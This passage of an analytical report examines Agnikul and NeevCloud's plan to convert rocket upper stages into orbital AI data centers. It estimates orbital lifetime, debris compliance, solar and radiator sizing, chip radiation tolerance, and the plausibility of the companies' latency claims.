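The saving is probably modest. A satellite's structure typically makes up about a fifth of its mass without propellant, so a 300–350 kg satellite might save 60 to 70 kg. Reusing the stage's flight computer and thrusters would save a little more. An ordinary stage doesn't carry the parts that make a data center expensive (chips, solar panels, batteries and radiators), so Agnikul or NeevCloud must pay for them in full.

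The equipment added to the stage also uses up capacity that Agnikul could sell, since each kilogram of it is one that the rocket can't carry for another customer. The empty stage itself takes up none of that capacity.

The old stage also makes the satellite harder to point. On POEM-3, the stage weighed about 920 kg and the experiments about 145 kg, so the stage made up more than 85 percent of the mass ISRO had to turn. Gravity also pulls slightly harder on the lower end of a long object, which tends to swing it upright, and thrusters or spinning wheels must resist this whenever the panels need to face another way. Agnikul would reduce the problem if it dropped the tanks, as its patent describes, but it would also lose much of the structure it gains by reusing the stage.

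Engineers also design a stage's shape for launch. It is narrow to fit the rocket, with thin walls to save weight and an engine at one end. A satellite designer starting from scratch would choose a flat shape with plenty of surface area for solar panels and radiators. An added module can make up for some of this, but it adds weight and moving parts.

Agnikul's plans for reusable rockets raise a further difficulty, because a stage that spends three to five years as a data center can't fly again in the meantime. *Agnikul sets sights on fully reusable rockets, unveils new plans* (Gupta, 2025) reports that the company announced in September 2025 that it would eventually leave no part of its rockets behind. The ₹200 crore of government support a year later is for a vehicle with "full-system reusability", according to IANS. Once Agnikul can recover upper stages, each one it leaves in orbit will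 cost it the price of building a replacement.

The debris claim is weaker than the cost claim. Ravichandran told NDTV that rockets "naturally leave behind upper stages in orbit" and that his technology turns them into "usable assets". An abandoned stage falls back within weeks from 350 km and usually within a few years from 500 km. Keeping it up for three to five years with large panels attached would expose more area to collisions for longer. The fair comparison is with a separate satellite of the same power, which would need the same panels and leave an empty stage nearby. Agnikul's design removes that extra object, and a working stage with thrusters can also avoid other traffic.

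### How long the satellite would stay up

A trace of air remains at these heights. A satellite that runs into it at more than 7.5 km/s loses energy and sinks into denser air, which pulls it down faster still. A circular orbit shrinks at the rate

ρ × (C × A / m) × √(μ × a)

where ρ is the density of the air, C a drag coefficient of about 2.2, A the area facing the airflow, m the satellite's mass, μ the Earth's gravitational parameter and a the distance from the Earth's center. The air density depends on height and on the Sun, which heats and swells the upper atmosphere when it is active, in a cycle of about 11 years.

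Two POEM flights provide a check on forecasts of orbital lifetime. POEM-3 started at 350 km on 1 January 2024 and re-entered on 21 March, after 80 days. POEM-4 launched on 30 December 2024 and fell into the Indian Ocean on 4 April 2025, after 95 days, according to The Hitavada's *PSLV Orbital platform Experiment Module re-enters Earth’s atmosphere* (2025). Both flew near the peak of the solar cycle. Such forecasts are rough. After POEM-3 had been in orbit for 25 days, ISRO expected it to last about 73 more, but it lasted about 55.

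POEM-3 weighed about a tonne and presented roughly 4 m² to the airflow, or 250 kg per square meter. Agnikul's satellite would have much less mass for its area. Suppose it weighs 600 kg, including the empty stage, and has 40 m² of panels, roughly what 10 kW requires. Panels that turn to follow the Sun would present about 25 m² to the airflow on average, and the body would add a few more, giving about 20 kg per square meter. If the panels stayed edge-on to the airflow, the figure would be about 120 kg per square meter.

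The table shows the POEM results scaled to those two cases using standard values for air density at different altitudes. The estimates assume no propulsion and could easily be off by 50%.

| Height and solar activity | Panels following the Sun | Panels edge-on |
|---|---|---|
| 350 km, as active as in 2024–25 | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| 350 km, average | 2 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 500 km, as active as in 2024–25 | 3 months | 16 months |
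| 500 km, average | 8 months | 4 years |

A first satellite of this size would probably not last even its one-month minimum at 350 km if its panels followed the Sun. At 500 km, it should last one to three months without propulsion. Agnikul could also fly much smaller panels on the first mission, which would lengthen the satellite's life but power fewer chips.

Lasting three to five years is much harder. Without propulsion, the satellite would have to fly near 500 km and keep its panels edge-on to the airflow. The panels can do that and still face the Sun only if the orbit follows the line between day and night. The published plan gives a range of heights but does not specify such an orbit. The next quiet period of the solar cycle could help. It should come around 2030, when the air at 500 km might be about a fifth as dense as average, and even a satellite with Sun-following panels could last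 a few years. But a business that plans to replace its fleet continually would also have to operate outside the quiet years.

The alternative is to counter the drag with thrusters. At 350 km, under average solar activity, drag on the Sun-following version would be about 13 millinewtons, little more than the weight of a paper clip. But the drag is continuous, so an electric thruster would use about 27 kg of propellant a year to cancel it, compared with only about 2 kg at 500 km. Simple cold-gas thrusters, which let compressed gas escape through a nozzle, would use almost 600 kg a year at 350 km and about 40 kg at 500 km. Any version meant to last for years should therefore fly near the top of the range with electric thrusters, which an ordinary upper stage does not carry.

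### Making the stage safe and bringing it down

The main international rules on debris are voluntary guidelines from the United Nations and from a committee of space agencies that includes ISRO. Under these guidelines, operators should avoid releasing objects in orbit, and once a spacecraft has finished its work, they should remove its stored energy and clear it from low orbit. The committee recommends clearing it within 25 years. In 2022 the US communications regulator adopted a five-year limit for the satellites it licenses. National authorities can make such terms binding when they authorize a launch.

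Agnikul should easily meet the time limits. A dead satellite with large panels at 500 km would normally come down within five years, and one at 350 km within weeks. Passivation takes more care because Agnikul has to do it twice. It must empty the rocket's tanks before the data center starts work, then drain the batteries and any thruster tanks years later. A satellite that has lost contact with the ground may be unable to do the second step. If Agnikul uses its patented design, it must also drop the last empty tanks before they reach orbital speed, or each launch will leave new debris.

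In April 2024, Somanath, then ISRO's chairman, announced a stricter goal for India, that all its space missions, public and private, should be free of debris by 2030. ISRO has presented the return of POEM-3 and POEM-4 as progress towards it. The agency lowered POEM-3 from 650 km to 350 km before the experiments began, so that the stage would fall soon after they finished. Agnikul can't start a mission lasting several years that way, so it would have to operate in a higher orbit and save enough propellant to come down at the end.

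NeevCloud plans to de-orbit failed units and launch replacements. That should work when only the chips have failed, because the stage can still point itself and fire its thrusters. If the power, the flight computer or the thrusters fail, the unit can only drift down and can't avoid other satellites. NeevCloud also can't replace just the computers, so every replacement needs a new stage and another launch.

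Some pieces may reach the ground, because rocket engines are built to withstand heat and parts of them can survive a re-entry that would burn up a light satellite. Space agencies commonly accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 that a single re-entry will injure someone. If each of 600 satellites carried that maximum risk, the chance of at least one injury would be about 6 percent, and it would recur every three to five years as the satellites were replaced.

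## Whether one satellite can power, cool and protect 500 AI chips

ISRO's converted stages powered a few hundred watts of equipment. Computer Weekly puts NeevCloud's initial deployments at 10–15 kW, and CRN Asia reports that the first satellite would have about 500 chips and a hosting platform of around 100 kg. If the satellite's total draw in sunlight is the upper figure, 15 kW, its solar panels have to produce that much power and its radiators have to shed it as infrared light. The chips also have to keep working while fast particles constantly hit them.

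### Solar panels for 15 kW

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces it. Good satellite solar cells turn about 30 percent of that into electricity, or 408 W/m². Gaps between the cells, heat, wiring and imperfect pointing take about a seventh of it, which leaves roughly 350 W/m². In full sun, the satellite would need

15,000 W ÷ 350 W/m² ≈ 43 m²

of panel. If each of the two wings were as wide as a 1.3 m rocket body, it would have to unfold to more than 16 m.

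Cheaper cells need a larger panel. The design paper for Google's Project Suncatcher, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), estimated the output of SpaceX's Starlink satellites by assuming 22 percent efficient cells that fill 90 percent of the panel. That gives about 270 W/m², so the same load would need 56 m² of panel.

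The satellite would also spend up to 35 minutes of each 93-minute orbit in eclipse. To keep 15 kW running through it, the batteries must deliver almost 9 kilowatt-hours, and the panels must put that energy back during the remaining 58 minutes while they also run the chips. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the balance, which in simplified form is

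panel power = load × [1 + (time in eclipse ÷ time in sunlight) ÷ battery efficiency]

With batteries that return 90 percent of the energy put into them, the panels must produce 25 kW, which takes 72 m². Turyshev's own base case works out to a larger area, about 85 m² for 15 kW of computing in an orbit with almost constant sunlight, because it allows for aging panels and the power the rest of the satellite uses.

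Google avoids most of the problem by choosing a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. During about three months of the year, a satellite in this orbit at 500 km would still pass through the Earth's shadow, for more than 20 minutes per orbit at worst. Agnikul's rocket would also carry less payload to such an orbit, because it would have to steer around Sri Lanka after launching from Sriharikota. Agnikul's way of handling eclipses suggests that it does not intend to use a dawn–dusk orbit.

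### Low power at night

In the PTI interview that NewsDrum published, Ravichandran said the satellites would switch to a low-power mode in eclipse, doing tasks such as sending data instead of heavy work, and return to full power in sunlight.

This saves a lot of weight. If the low-power mode draws 1 kW, the batteries need to deliver only about 0.6 kWh per eclipse, and the panels can stay close to 43 m². But the chips then stand idle for up to 38 percent of the time, or about nine hours a day.

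The timing of those hours matters more than their number for a service sold as "continuous". At midnight, a satellite low over India is usually in the Earth's shadow, and so is every other satellite nearby. Around the equinoxes, any satellite passing directly over a user near the equator between about 7:30 p.m. and 4:30 a.m. would be in eclipse. NeevCloud can't solve this by launching more satellites into the same orbits, because they would all be in shadow over the same place at the same hours.

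Ravichandran compared the arrangement to the one imaging satellites already use. The comparison is weak because a satellite with an ordinary camera can photograph little at night, so it loses almost nothing by sitting idle then. Border guards and ships, both on the companies' list of customers, need answers at night too.

NeevCloud could pass night-time requests to satellites still in sunlight, but these might be thousands of kilometers away, and reaching them would require fast links. It could also run only some of the chips at night. Running 100 of the 500 at full power would take 3 kW, or about 1.8 kilowatt-hours per eclipse. That seems the most practical compromise, though it would leave the service with a fifth of its capacity at night.

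### The size of the radiator

Nearly all of the 15 kW ends up as heat, which the satellite has to radiate away. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface emits:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the surface radiates; σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴; A is the area; and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter emits 413 watts. To shed 15 kW, the satellite would need 36 m² of surface, or an 18 m² panel that radiates from both faces.

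The radiator also absorbs infrared from the Earth and sunlight the Earth reflects. Even a panel that stays edge-on to both the Earth and the Sun would absorb roughly 75 W/m² on each face. A white face pointed directly at the Sun would absorb about 270 W/m², and more as the paint aged. In the favorable edge-on case, each face sheds a net 338 W/m², so the panel must grow to 22 m². If the radiator also faces parts of the satellite, as most do, it might need 27 m².

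A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because the emitted power rises with the fourth power of temperature.

| Radiator temperature | Emitted per face | Left after absorbed heat | Two-sided panel for 15 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 °C (300 K) | 413 W/m² | 338 W/m² | 22 m² |
| 57 °C (330 K) | 605 W/m² | 530 W/m² | 14 m² |
| 77 °C (350 K) | 766 W/m² | 691 W/m² | 11 m² |
| 97 °C (370 K) | 956 W/m² | 881 W/m² | 9 m² |

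The chips limit how far a designer can go down this table. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so each chip must be warmer than its cooling plate, the plate warmer than the coolant, and the coolant warmer than the radiator. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that is fairly optimistic about the idea, notes that modern GPUs slow themselves down at 83–85 °C and puts the useful limit for the coolant at perhaps 40–60 °C.

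van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, started from a higher temperature. Elon Musk had said that GPUs are designed to run at 370 K, and at that temperature van Berkel found that a 40 kW Starlink satellite would need only 19 m² of two-sided radiator. The calculation ignores absorbed heat and the drop in temperature between chip and radiator, so a real design at 40 kW would need more. For NeevCloud's 15 kW, 14 to 27 m² is a reasonable range.

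The stage can provide only a little of this. A tank 1.3 m wide and 3 m long has about 12 m² of skin, which could radiate perhaps 2 to 3 kW of heat at room temperature. The rest would need fold-out panels, which would add to the drag.

An alternative is to spread the chips across the back of the solar panels and let the panels radiate the heat. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes such a design, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect satellites to move in the same direction eventually. The design would suit small chips well. Five hundred of them on 43 m² would sit about 30 cm apart, and a panel that radiated evenly from both faces would settle at around 60 to 70 °C, which may be tolerable if the panel can spread each chip's heat sideways. The model in New Delhi had its computers in a single box on top of the stage, so Agnikul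 and NeevCloud do not seem to have chosen this design.

### "Free cooling" and power usage effectiveness

Agnikul engineer S. Nani correctly told NDTV that the satellite has to radiate all its heat because conduction and convection can't carry any away. Ravichandran went further in the PTI interview, saying that cooling is "much more efficient" in space because the surroundings are close to absolute zero.

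The cold background helps less than this suggests. A radiator at 300 K loses 413 W/m² when it faces empty space, and would still lose 287 W/m² if it faced a surface at −50 °C. Water flowing past a warm metal plate can remove tens of thousands of watts per square meter, so for a given area, cooling in orbit is far less effective than liquid cooling on the ground. Ravichandran has a better case on running costs, since a radiator consumes no water and needs no chiller.

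Others in the industry are more cautious. A. K. Bhatt, who heads the Indian Space Association, said the idea that cooling is easy in orbit is only half true, according to Inc42's *The Cloud Beyond The Clouds* (2026). Philip Johnston, whose company Starcloud has flown a data-center GPU, considers heat and radiation the two hardest problems, according to Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, an investor's summary of an interview with him.

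Sen told Computer Weekly that an orbital data center should have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) "closer to 1.0" than even the best sites on the ground. PUE is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean that no energy went to cooling, lighting or conversion losses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a range of 1.09 to 1.4 for data centers in the United States.

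Turyshev counts power conversion, coolant pumps, pointing, thrusters and radios as a satellite's overheads. If conversion takes 8 percent of the 15 kW and everything else takes 5 percent, 13 kW reaches the chips and the PUE is 1.15. That would be good, but some data centers on the ground already have a lower PUE.

PUE is also a poor way to compare orbital and ground data centers. Operators on the ground track it because they pay for every kilowatt-hour. In orbit, sunlight is free, and the expense is in building and launching the panels and radiators, which PUE leaves out. A satellite with an enormous radiator and no pumps would have a nearly perfect PUE but might be too heavy to launch.

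### Can it fit in 100 kg?

Turyshev collects current figures for the weight of each part. Complete solar arrays produce 30 to 165 watts per kilogram. Batteries hold 150 to 265 watt-hours per kilogram, but a satellite can use only part of that capacity, because deep discharges wear batteries out and a five-year mission includes almost 30,000 eclipses. Radiators weigh 2 to 10 kg per square meter, including pipes, hinges and protection against punctures.

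The table applies these ranges to the 15 kW satellite, with a 25 m² radiator. The middle column uses 100 W/kg for the panels, 64 usable watt-hours per kilogram for the batteries and 5 kg/m² for the radiator.

| | Lightest | Middle | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-power mode in eclipse** | | | |
| Panels, 15 kW | 91 kg | 150 kg | 500 kg |
| Batteries, 0.6 kWh | 3 kg | 9 kg | 19 kg |
| Radiator | 50 kg | 125 kg | 250 kg |
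| Total | 144 kg | 284 kg | 769 kg |
| **Full power throughout** | | | |
| Panels, 25 kW | 152 kg | 250 kg | 833 kg |
| Batteries, 8.8 kWh | 46 kg | 137 kg | 278 kg |
| Radiator | 50 kg | 125 kg | 250 kg |
| Total | 248 kg | 512 kg | 1,361 kg |

Even the lightest combination exceeds 100 kg before Agnikul adds equipment to point and steer the satellite or communicate with the ground. A hotter radiator would reduce the total, but the panels alone weigh 91 kg.

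The radiator figures are the least certain. Forethought puts the radiators on the International Space Station, a 1990s design, at about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, NeevCloud would need more than a tonne of radiator. Forethought infers about 90 W/kg from NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite panels and estimates that new designs could reach 170 to 360 W/kg, which would cut the weight to 40–90 kg. Nobody has flown radiators that light at the scale of a data center. Starcloud may be the next to try, as it planned a large deployable radiator for its second satellite, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*.

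Forethought also concludes that cooling would be only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost of an orbital data center. This is consistent with the table because chips make up most of a large data center's cost, so a radiator can be a small part of the total and still be too heavy for a small rocket.

Satellites already in orbit provide a check on the whole budget. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list the second-generation Starlink at 575 kg with an estimated 28 kW of solar power, or about 20 kg per kilowatt. The first generation comes to 37 kg per kilowatt, and OneWeb's communications satellites to almost 190. Van Berkel uses slightly different Starlink figures and gets 20 to 30. A 100 kg platform for 15 kW would be less than 7 kg per kilowatt, about a third of what SpaceX has achieved after building thousands of satellites. The comparison is slightly unfair to Agnikul, because Starlink's weight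 includes its radios and structure, while the converted upper stage would supply some structure that the companies don't count in the 100 kg.

The plan looks much more reasonable if some of the panels and radiators belong to NeevCloud's share. The platform and the 300–350 kg satellite together weigh 400–450 kg. With the middle values and low power in eclipse, 116 to 166 kg would remain for the chips, circuit boards, shielding, radio and thrusters, which is tight but not absurd. The equipment needed for full power throughout the orbit would not fit within the total mass. However, Vishwakarma describes the 300–350 kg as AI chips, storage and computing systems, and neither company has published a breakdown that includes the power supply.

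The rocket also limits computing power, since Agnikul's spring schedule offered at most 300 kg of payload. Turyshev estimates that a complete orbital data center needs 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of computing. At those ratios, a 300 kg satellite could run 5 to 9 kW of chips, and the 100 kg offered on the first flight could run 2 or 3 kW. Agnikul's first data center is therefore likely to have well under 15 kW.

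### What a 30-watt chip can do

Split equally among 500 chips, the 15 kW gives each at most 30 watts, or 26 after the overheads. That suits the kind of small accelerator used in robots, cameras and drones. The same 15 kW would run only nine of the GPUs in one of Nvidia's 120 kW racks, including their share of the rack's other equipment.

One example is Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module that draws about 25 watts at full load in its standard modes. It has up to 16 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at about 100 gigabytes per second. A data-center GPU such as the H100 draws up to 700 watts and reads more than 3,000 gigabytes per second. The difference in memory speed matters because a chip running a language model reads nearly all of the model's weights, or stored values, for every word or part of a word it produces.

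Ten million calls a day is 0.23 a second for each chip, which is a very light load if the calls only sort images. A module of this type can classify more than a thousand small pictures a second, so one could handle all ten million calls. Even if every call involved a large satellite image cut into 2,000 pieces, each chip would have to process about 460 pieces a second, which is still feasible.

Text takes much more work. A small language model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, occupies 4 gigabytes. At 100 gigabytes per second, the chip can read the whole model 25 times a second, which lets it produce about 25 word fragments a second. An answer of 200 fragments, or about 150 words, takes eight seconds. If the chips work only in sunlight, each receives a call every 2.7 seconds on average, so it must produce about three answers at once. Software can do this by reading the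 weights once and using them for several users. Ten million short answers a day from a small model is therefore plausible in theory.

The energy budget is also tight. Fifteen kilowatts for 15 sunlit hours a day, divided among ten million calls, is 0.02 watt-hours per call. In 2025, Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. Models have become more efficient since then, but NeevCloud would still have to keep its answers short and its models small.

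The other published figure, 100,000 concurrent users, amounts to 200 per chip. If all 200 were waiting for text at once, the chip would have to hold 200 conversations in memory. With a typical 8-billion-weight model, each conversation of 1,000 word fragments takes about 130 megabytes, so 200 would need 26 gigabytes, more than the module has. The figure must therefore refer to people who are only signed in, or to much lighter tasks.

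Large models would be hard to offer. A model with 400 billion weights would fill at least 13 of these modules, even when compressed to half a byte per weight. To generate each answer, the modules would have to pass data back and forth repeatedly over links far slower than those inside a data-center rack.

Inc42 reports that Sen instead expects radiation-hardened processors, probably custom-built for inference, with a working life of four to five years. A custom design could do more per watt than a general-purpose module, but it usually takes years and many millions of dollars to develop. In November, Ravichandran told Business Standard that no company leads in space-grade GPUs, so NeevCloud probably can't buy such a chip ready-made. An existing commercial chip is more likely for a first flight in 2027.

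### What radiation does to chips

Most of the harmful radiation in low Earth orbit is fast protons and electrons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field, and cosmic rays from outside the solar system. These particles affect chips in two ways.

The first is slow damage. Particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, and over months or years the chip leaks more current, slows down and finally fails. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram.

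A single particle can also cause an immediate error by leaving a track of charge that flips a stored bit. The program may crash, or it may keep running and give a wrong answer, which engineers call silent data corruption. Occasionally a particle causes latch-up, in which a large current flows through the chip and can burn it out unless a protective circuit quickly cuts the power.

Google has published the most relevant test. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Trillium-generation TPU and its host server in a 67 MeV proton beam at a cyclotron in California. They left the heat sinks on so the chip could run at full power, and ran memory tests, calculation tests and a complete language-model workload during exposure.

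The team estimated a dose of 150 rads a year in Google's proposed orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, or 750 rads over five years. The chip's high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part and began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads. Everything else still worked at 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested, and no part failed permanently from accumulated dose.

Silent errors appeared much sooner, about once every 17 rads. In orbit, each chip would have about nine a year, or one in roughly 3 million answers if it gave one answer per second. Memory errors too large for the chip to correct came once every 44 rads, or three to four times a year. The server's processor and memory each crashed about once every 400 to 450 rads, so one or the other would crash about every year and a half.

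If NeevCloud's chips were equally sensitive, 500 of them would produce about a dozen silent errors a day. Among ten million calls, that would be less than one error per 800,000 calls. The real number could be lower because smaller chips are hit by fewer particles, and much of NeevCloud's planned altitude range is below Google's 650 km, where there are fewer trapped protons.

These results are encouraging, but they apply to one type of chip. The proton beam also didn't reproduce the heavy particles in cosmic rays, which are more likely than protons to cause latch-up. NeevCloud would have to test its own chip, because the types of error depend on a chip's architecture, its memory and the number format it uses, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field.

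Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per GPU per year, while Google's measurements imply more than three for its TPU. Google's figure deserves more weight because it comes from a test of an AI chip, although it too could be wrong for a different chip and orbit. An operator running inference could manage either rate by reloading the model and repeating the request.

### Shielding and error correction

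Metal walls reduce the accumulated dose by stopping electrons and slow protons, but they are heavy. Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so a 1 m by 1 m by 0.5 m box with walls that thick would weigh 108 kg, more than the entire published platform. In practice, the tanks, batteries and circuit boards would provide some of the protection.

The first satellite could use much less shielding. Even if thinner walls let through ten times Google's estimated dose, the chips would receive about 375 rads in three months, well below the level at which the TPU's memory began to show irregularities. At the same rate, a satellite meant to last five years would receive 7,500 rads and would need thicker walls or more radiation-resistant chips.

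Shielding does little against the fastest particles. The protons in Google's test could pass through about 18 mm of aluminum. The satellite therefore has to tolerate single errors, using well-established methods. Error-correcting memory typically stores eight extra bits with every 64, so that it can repair any one flipped bit and detect two. Scrubbing reads through the memory regularly and repairs single errors before a second one occurs in the same group of bits. Without these repairs, a flipped bit in an AI model's stored weights can affect every later answer until the software reloads the model.

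*AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends several layers of protection, including repeating critical calculations, saving progress and checking the output. If NeevCloud ran every request on two chips and compared the answers, it would halve the satellite's capacity. It could reserve this duplication for defense or medical customers and accept occasional errors elsewhere.

Radiation-hardened chips make fewer errors, but van Berkel rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit because they are costly, slower and several generations behind. Starlink uses hardened chips for some functions. NeevCloud could do the same, using a small hardened computer to monitor ordinary AI chips, restart them after a crash and cut their power after a latch-up. This would be more practical than hardening all 500 chips.

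### Commercial computers in orbit

In the longest published test of ordinary computers in orbit, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) sent two unmodified servers to the International Space Station in 2017 and kept two identical ones on the ground. The pair in orbit stayed for 657 days and produced no wrong results, according to *On the Edge of the Edge* (Smith, 2021).

The servers had no radiation shielding beyond the station and their own aluminum case, according to Data Center Dynamics. They recorded more correctable memory errors than the pair on the ground. HPE ran one server fast and the other slow, and both had about the same number of errors. When the software detected conditions outside the normal range, it slowed the computer, then idled it and, as a last resort, switched it off. It also stopped using any section of memory that needed too many corrections.

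Other parts did worse, with nine of the 20 solid-state disks and one of the four power supplies failing. Spare copies of the data and spare power supplies kept the servers running. Eng Lim Goh, who led the project, told The Register that he suspected the disks' controllers rather than their memory, because some disks worked again after a restart (*HPE's Eng Lim Goh on spaceborne computers, NASA medals*, 2019).

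The station flies at about 400 km, within the range Agnikul plans to use, so this is good evidence that commercial processors can survive the radiation there. It is weak evidence for the rest of NeevCloud's plan, because the servers sat in a pressurized cabin with the station's power and cooling, and they did not use AI chips. If NeevCloud's disks failed at a similar rate, about a fifth would still work after five years.

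Starcloud's 60 kg satellite is closer to what NeevCloud intends, because its data-center GPU works in a vacuum. Another GPU on board, an Nvidia A6000, failed during the launch, according to The Next Web. Engineers can reduce that risk by shaking the hardware on the ground before launch. With 500 chips, though, NeevCloud should expect to lose a few before the service starts.

### Chips that nobody can repair

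Because NeevCloud plans to replace only whole satellites, each failed chip would reduce a satellite's capacity until the end of its life.

Forethought derives a failure rate of about 9 percent a year from data on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 hardware failures in the 54 days Meta ran it. At that rate, 455 of 500 chips would still work after one year, 377 after three and 312 after five. NeevCloud would have to launch about 800 to have 500 working after five years. Spare chips that stay switched off would add weight and cost but need no extra solar panels or radiators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider spares the simplest way to handle failures.

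The actual rate could be higher or lower. Meta's GPUs each use more than 20 times as much power as NeevCloud's chips would, and smaller, cooler chips may well last longer. But Agnikul's low-power mode would let the chips cool in every eclipse and heat up again in sunlight, about 5,600 times a year, a strain that servers on the ground rarely face. Metal, silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm, so each cycle slightly bends the solder joints that hold them together, and after enough cycles the joints crack. NeevCloud could limit the damage by heating the chips during eclipses, but the heaters would draw on the same small battery.

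## Whether computing in orbit gives faster answers on the ground

NeevCloud's argument about speed, pieced together from the February statement and Sen's interviews, has three premises:

- More than 80 percent of the world's people live over 200 milliseconds (ms) from the nearest AI data center.
- A satellite overhead can respond in under 15 ms.
- Drones, remote surgery and border surveillance need responses that fast.

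Sen gave Computer Weekly the 15 ms figure and compared it with 100–200 ms for data centers on the ground. NeevCloud's blog post *Project Orion* gives a latency of less than 10 ms "in optimized scenarios", while Sen told NDTV that latency could be "less than half a second". Half a second is more than 30 times as long as 15 ms, and longer than the 200 ms delay that the satellites are meant to eliminate. The shorter figures may cover only the signal's trip, while the longer one may cover the whole wait for an answer, but Sen did not say so.

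### How far people are from a data center

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 km a second. If distance were the only cause of delay, a data center with a 200 ms round trip would be 20,000 km from the user, on the opposite side of the Earth. Real cables take detours, and *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) assumes their routes are 1.5 times as long as the direct distance. That would put the data center about 13,700 km away, roughly the distance from Chennai to Washington.

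Most people live much closer to a data center than that. NeevCloud has sites in Indore and Raipur (Kumar, 2026, *India Takes AI to Space*), and everyone in mainland India lives within about 1,800 km of one of them, or 26 ms by cable. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, and both have AI data centers, so distance can't put 80 percent of humanity beyond 200 ms.

Latencies between Google's cloud regions, which include Mumbai, Delhi and Johannesburg, also make the claim hard to believe. *Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms* (2025), a paper about a cryptocurrency network, compares them by continent. The typical latency to other continents averages 143 ms from North America and 210 ms from South America, the highest of any continent. A request from a phone takes longer than one between two data centers, but a request from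 Chennai doesn't need to cross an ocean to reach a GPU. Sen's figure of 100–200 ms for ground data centers is about right for one on another continent but far too high for the nearest one.

NeevCloud has not published a source for the 80 percent or defined "AI data center". If the company counted only the giant American sites, many Indians would be about 200 ms away from one, but that definition would also exclude a satellite with 500 small chips.

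### Where long delays come from

Some people do wait that long for their device to look up a website's numerical address, which it has to do before it can open the site. *Public DNS Resolvers Meet Content Delivery Networks* (2025) cites earlier measurements in which lookups through two popular services took around 100 ms or more in Asia, South America, Oceania and Africa. With one of the services, African users waited more than 200 ms.

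One cause is routing. Networks exchange traffic only where they have agreements and cables, so a message between neighboring countries may travel through a distant one. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025), which uses data from a worldwide network of measuring devices, found that traffic in Central Asia depends heavily on several foreign countries.

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, had the same problem in Africa. Before 2025, its only African connection point serving nearby countries was in Lagos, and most of its users on the continent had long delays even with satellites overhead, according to *Investigating Web Content Delivery Performance over Starlink* (2025). After Starlink added connection points on the ground, delays roughly halved in most African countries, and by May 2025 they were comparable to those in North America and Europe.

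Either a computer on the satellite or a rack of GPUs beside the new connection point would also have avoided the detour, but technicians could repair the rack.

The last stretch of the network before the user is another common cause of delay. A crowded mobile network or a weak signal can add tens or hundreds of milliseconds. An orbital data center doesn't help users without a satellite terminal, because their requests still have to cross the same bad connection first. Roughly a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet. Many of them lack a device or can't afford a data plan, and faster AI wouldn't solve either problem.

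### How fast a satellite can respond

The distance d from a user to a satellite depends on its height h and its elevation e, the angle above the horizon:

d = √((R sin e)² + 2Rh + h²) − R sin e

Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. A satellite at an altitude of 500 km is 500 km away when it is overhead and 1,695 km away when it is 10° above the horizon, about the lowest useful angle. Light makes the round trip in 3.3 ms from overhead and 11.3 ms from 10°. For a satellite at an altitude of 350 km, the round trip takes between 2.3 and 8.7 ms.

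Sen's 15 ms is therefore long enough to include the signal's trip. News9Live's *NeevCloud's Project Orion is sovereign AI compute infrastructure in orbit* (2026) carried a claim of less than 10 ms worldwide, which is harder to accept. It also gives heights of 550 to 1,200 km, which conflict with the 350–500 km published elsewhere. From 1,200 km, the round trip takes 8 ms when the satellite is overhead and 21 ms when it is low in the sky.

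Radio equipment adds more delay. Many users share each satellite's radio channel, so a terminal has to wait its turn to transmit, and data may then wait in a queue. In mid-2025, SpaceX put Starlink's median latency in the United States at about 26 ms during busy hours. Starlink's signals travel between ground and satellite four times, up and down with the request and again with the reply. At Starlink's usual height of about 550 km, those four trips take 7 to 11 ms, which leaves 15 to 19 ms for everything else. Using a chip in orbit takes only two trips, so with Starlink's equipment it could respond in around 20 ms, plus computing time.

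Computing an answer usually takes much longer than sending the signal. The benchmark that Troch and colleagues used implies that data-center hardware needs about half a second to read a prompt of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and about three seconds for 32,000, before it starts generating the answer. Even with a small language model, a chip that fits NeevCloud's power budget would need about 40 ms per token, so it couldn't deliver the first word within 15 ms.

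The table compares two ways to answer a short question from someone in India who has a satellite dish. It assumes the ground data center produces 100 tokens a second, the slower of two speeds that Troch and colleagues treat as typical.

| | Chip in orbit | Ground data center, via satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to and from the satellite | 3–11 ms | 7–23 ms |
| Radio access, queues and equipment | 15–19 ms | 15–19 ms |
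| Cable to the data center and back | None | Up to 26 ms |
| Writing a 150-word answer | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |

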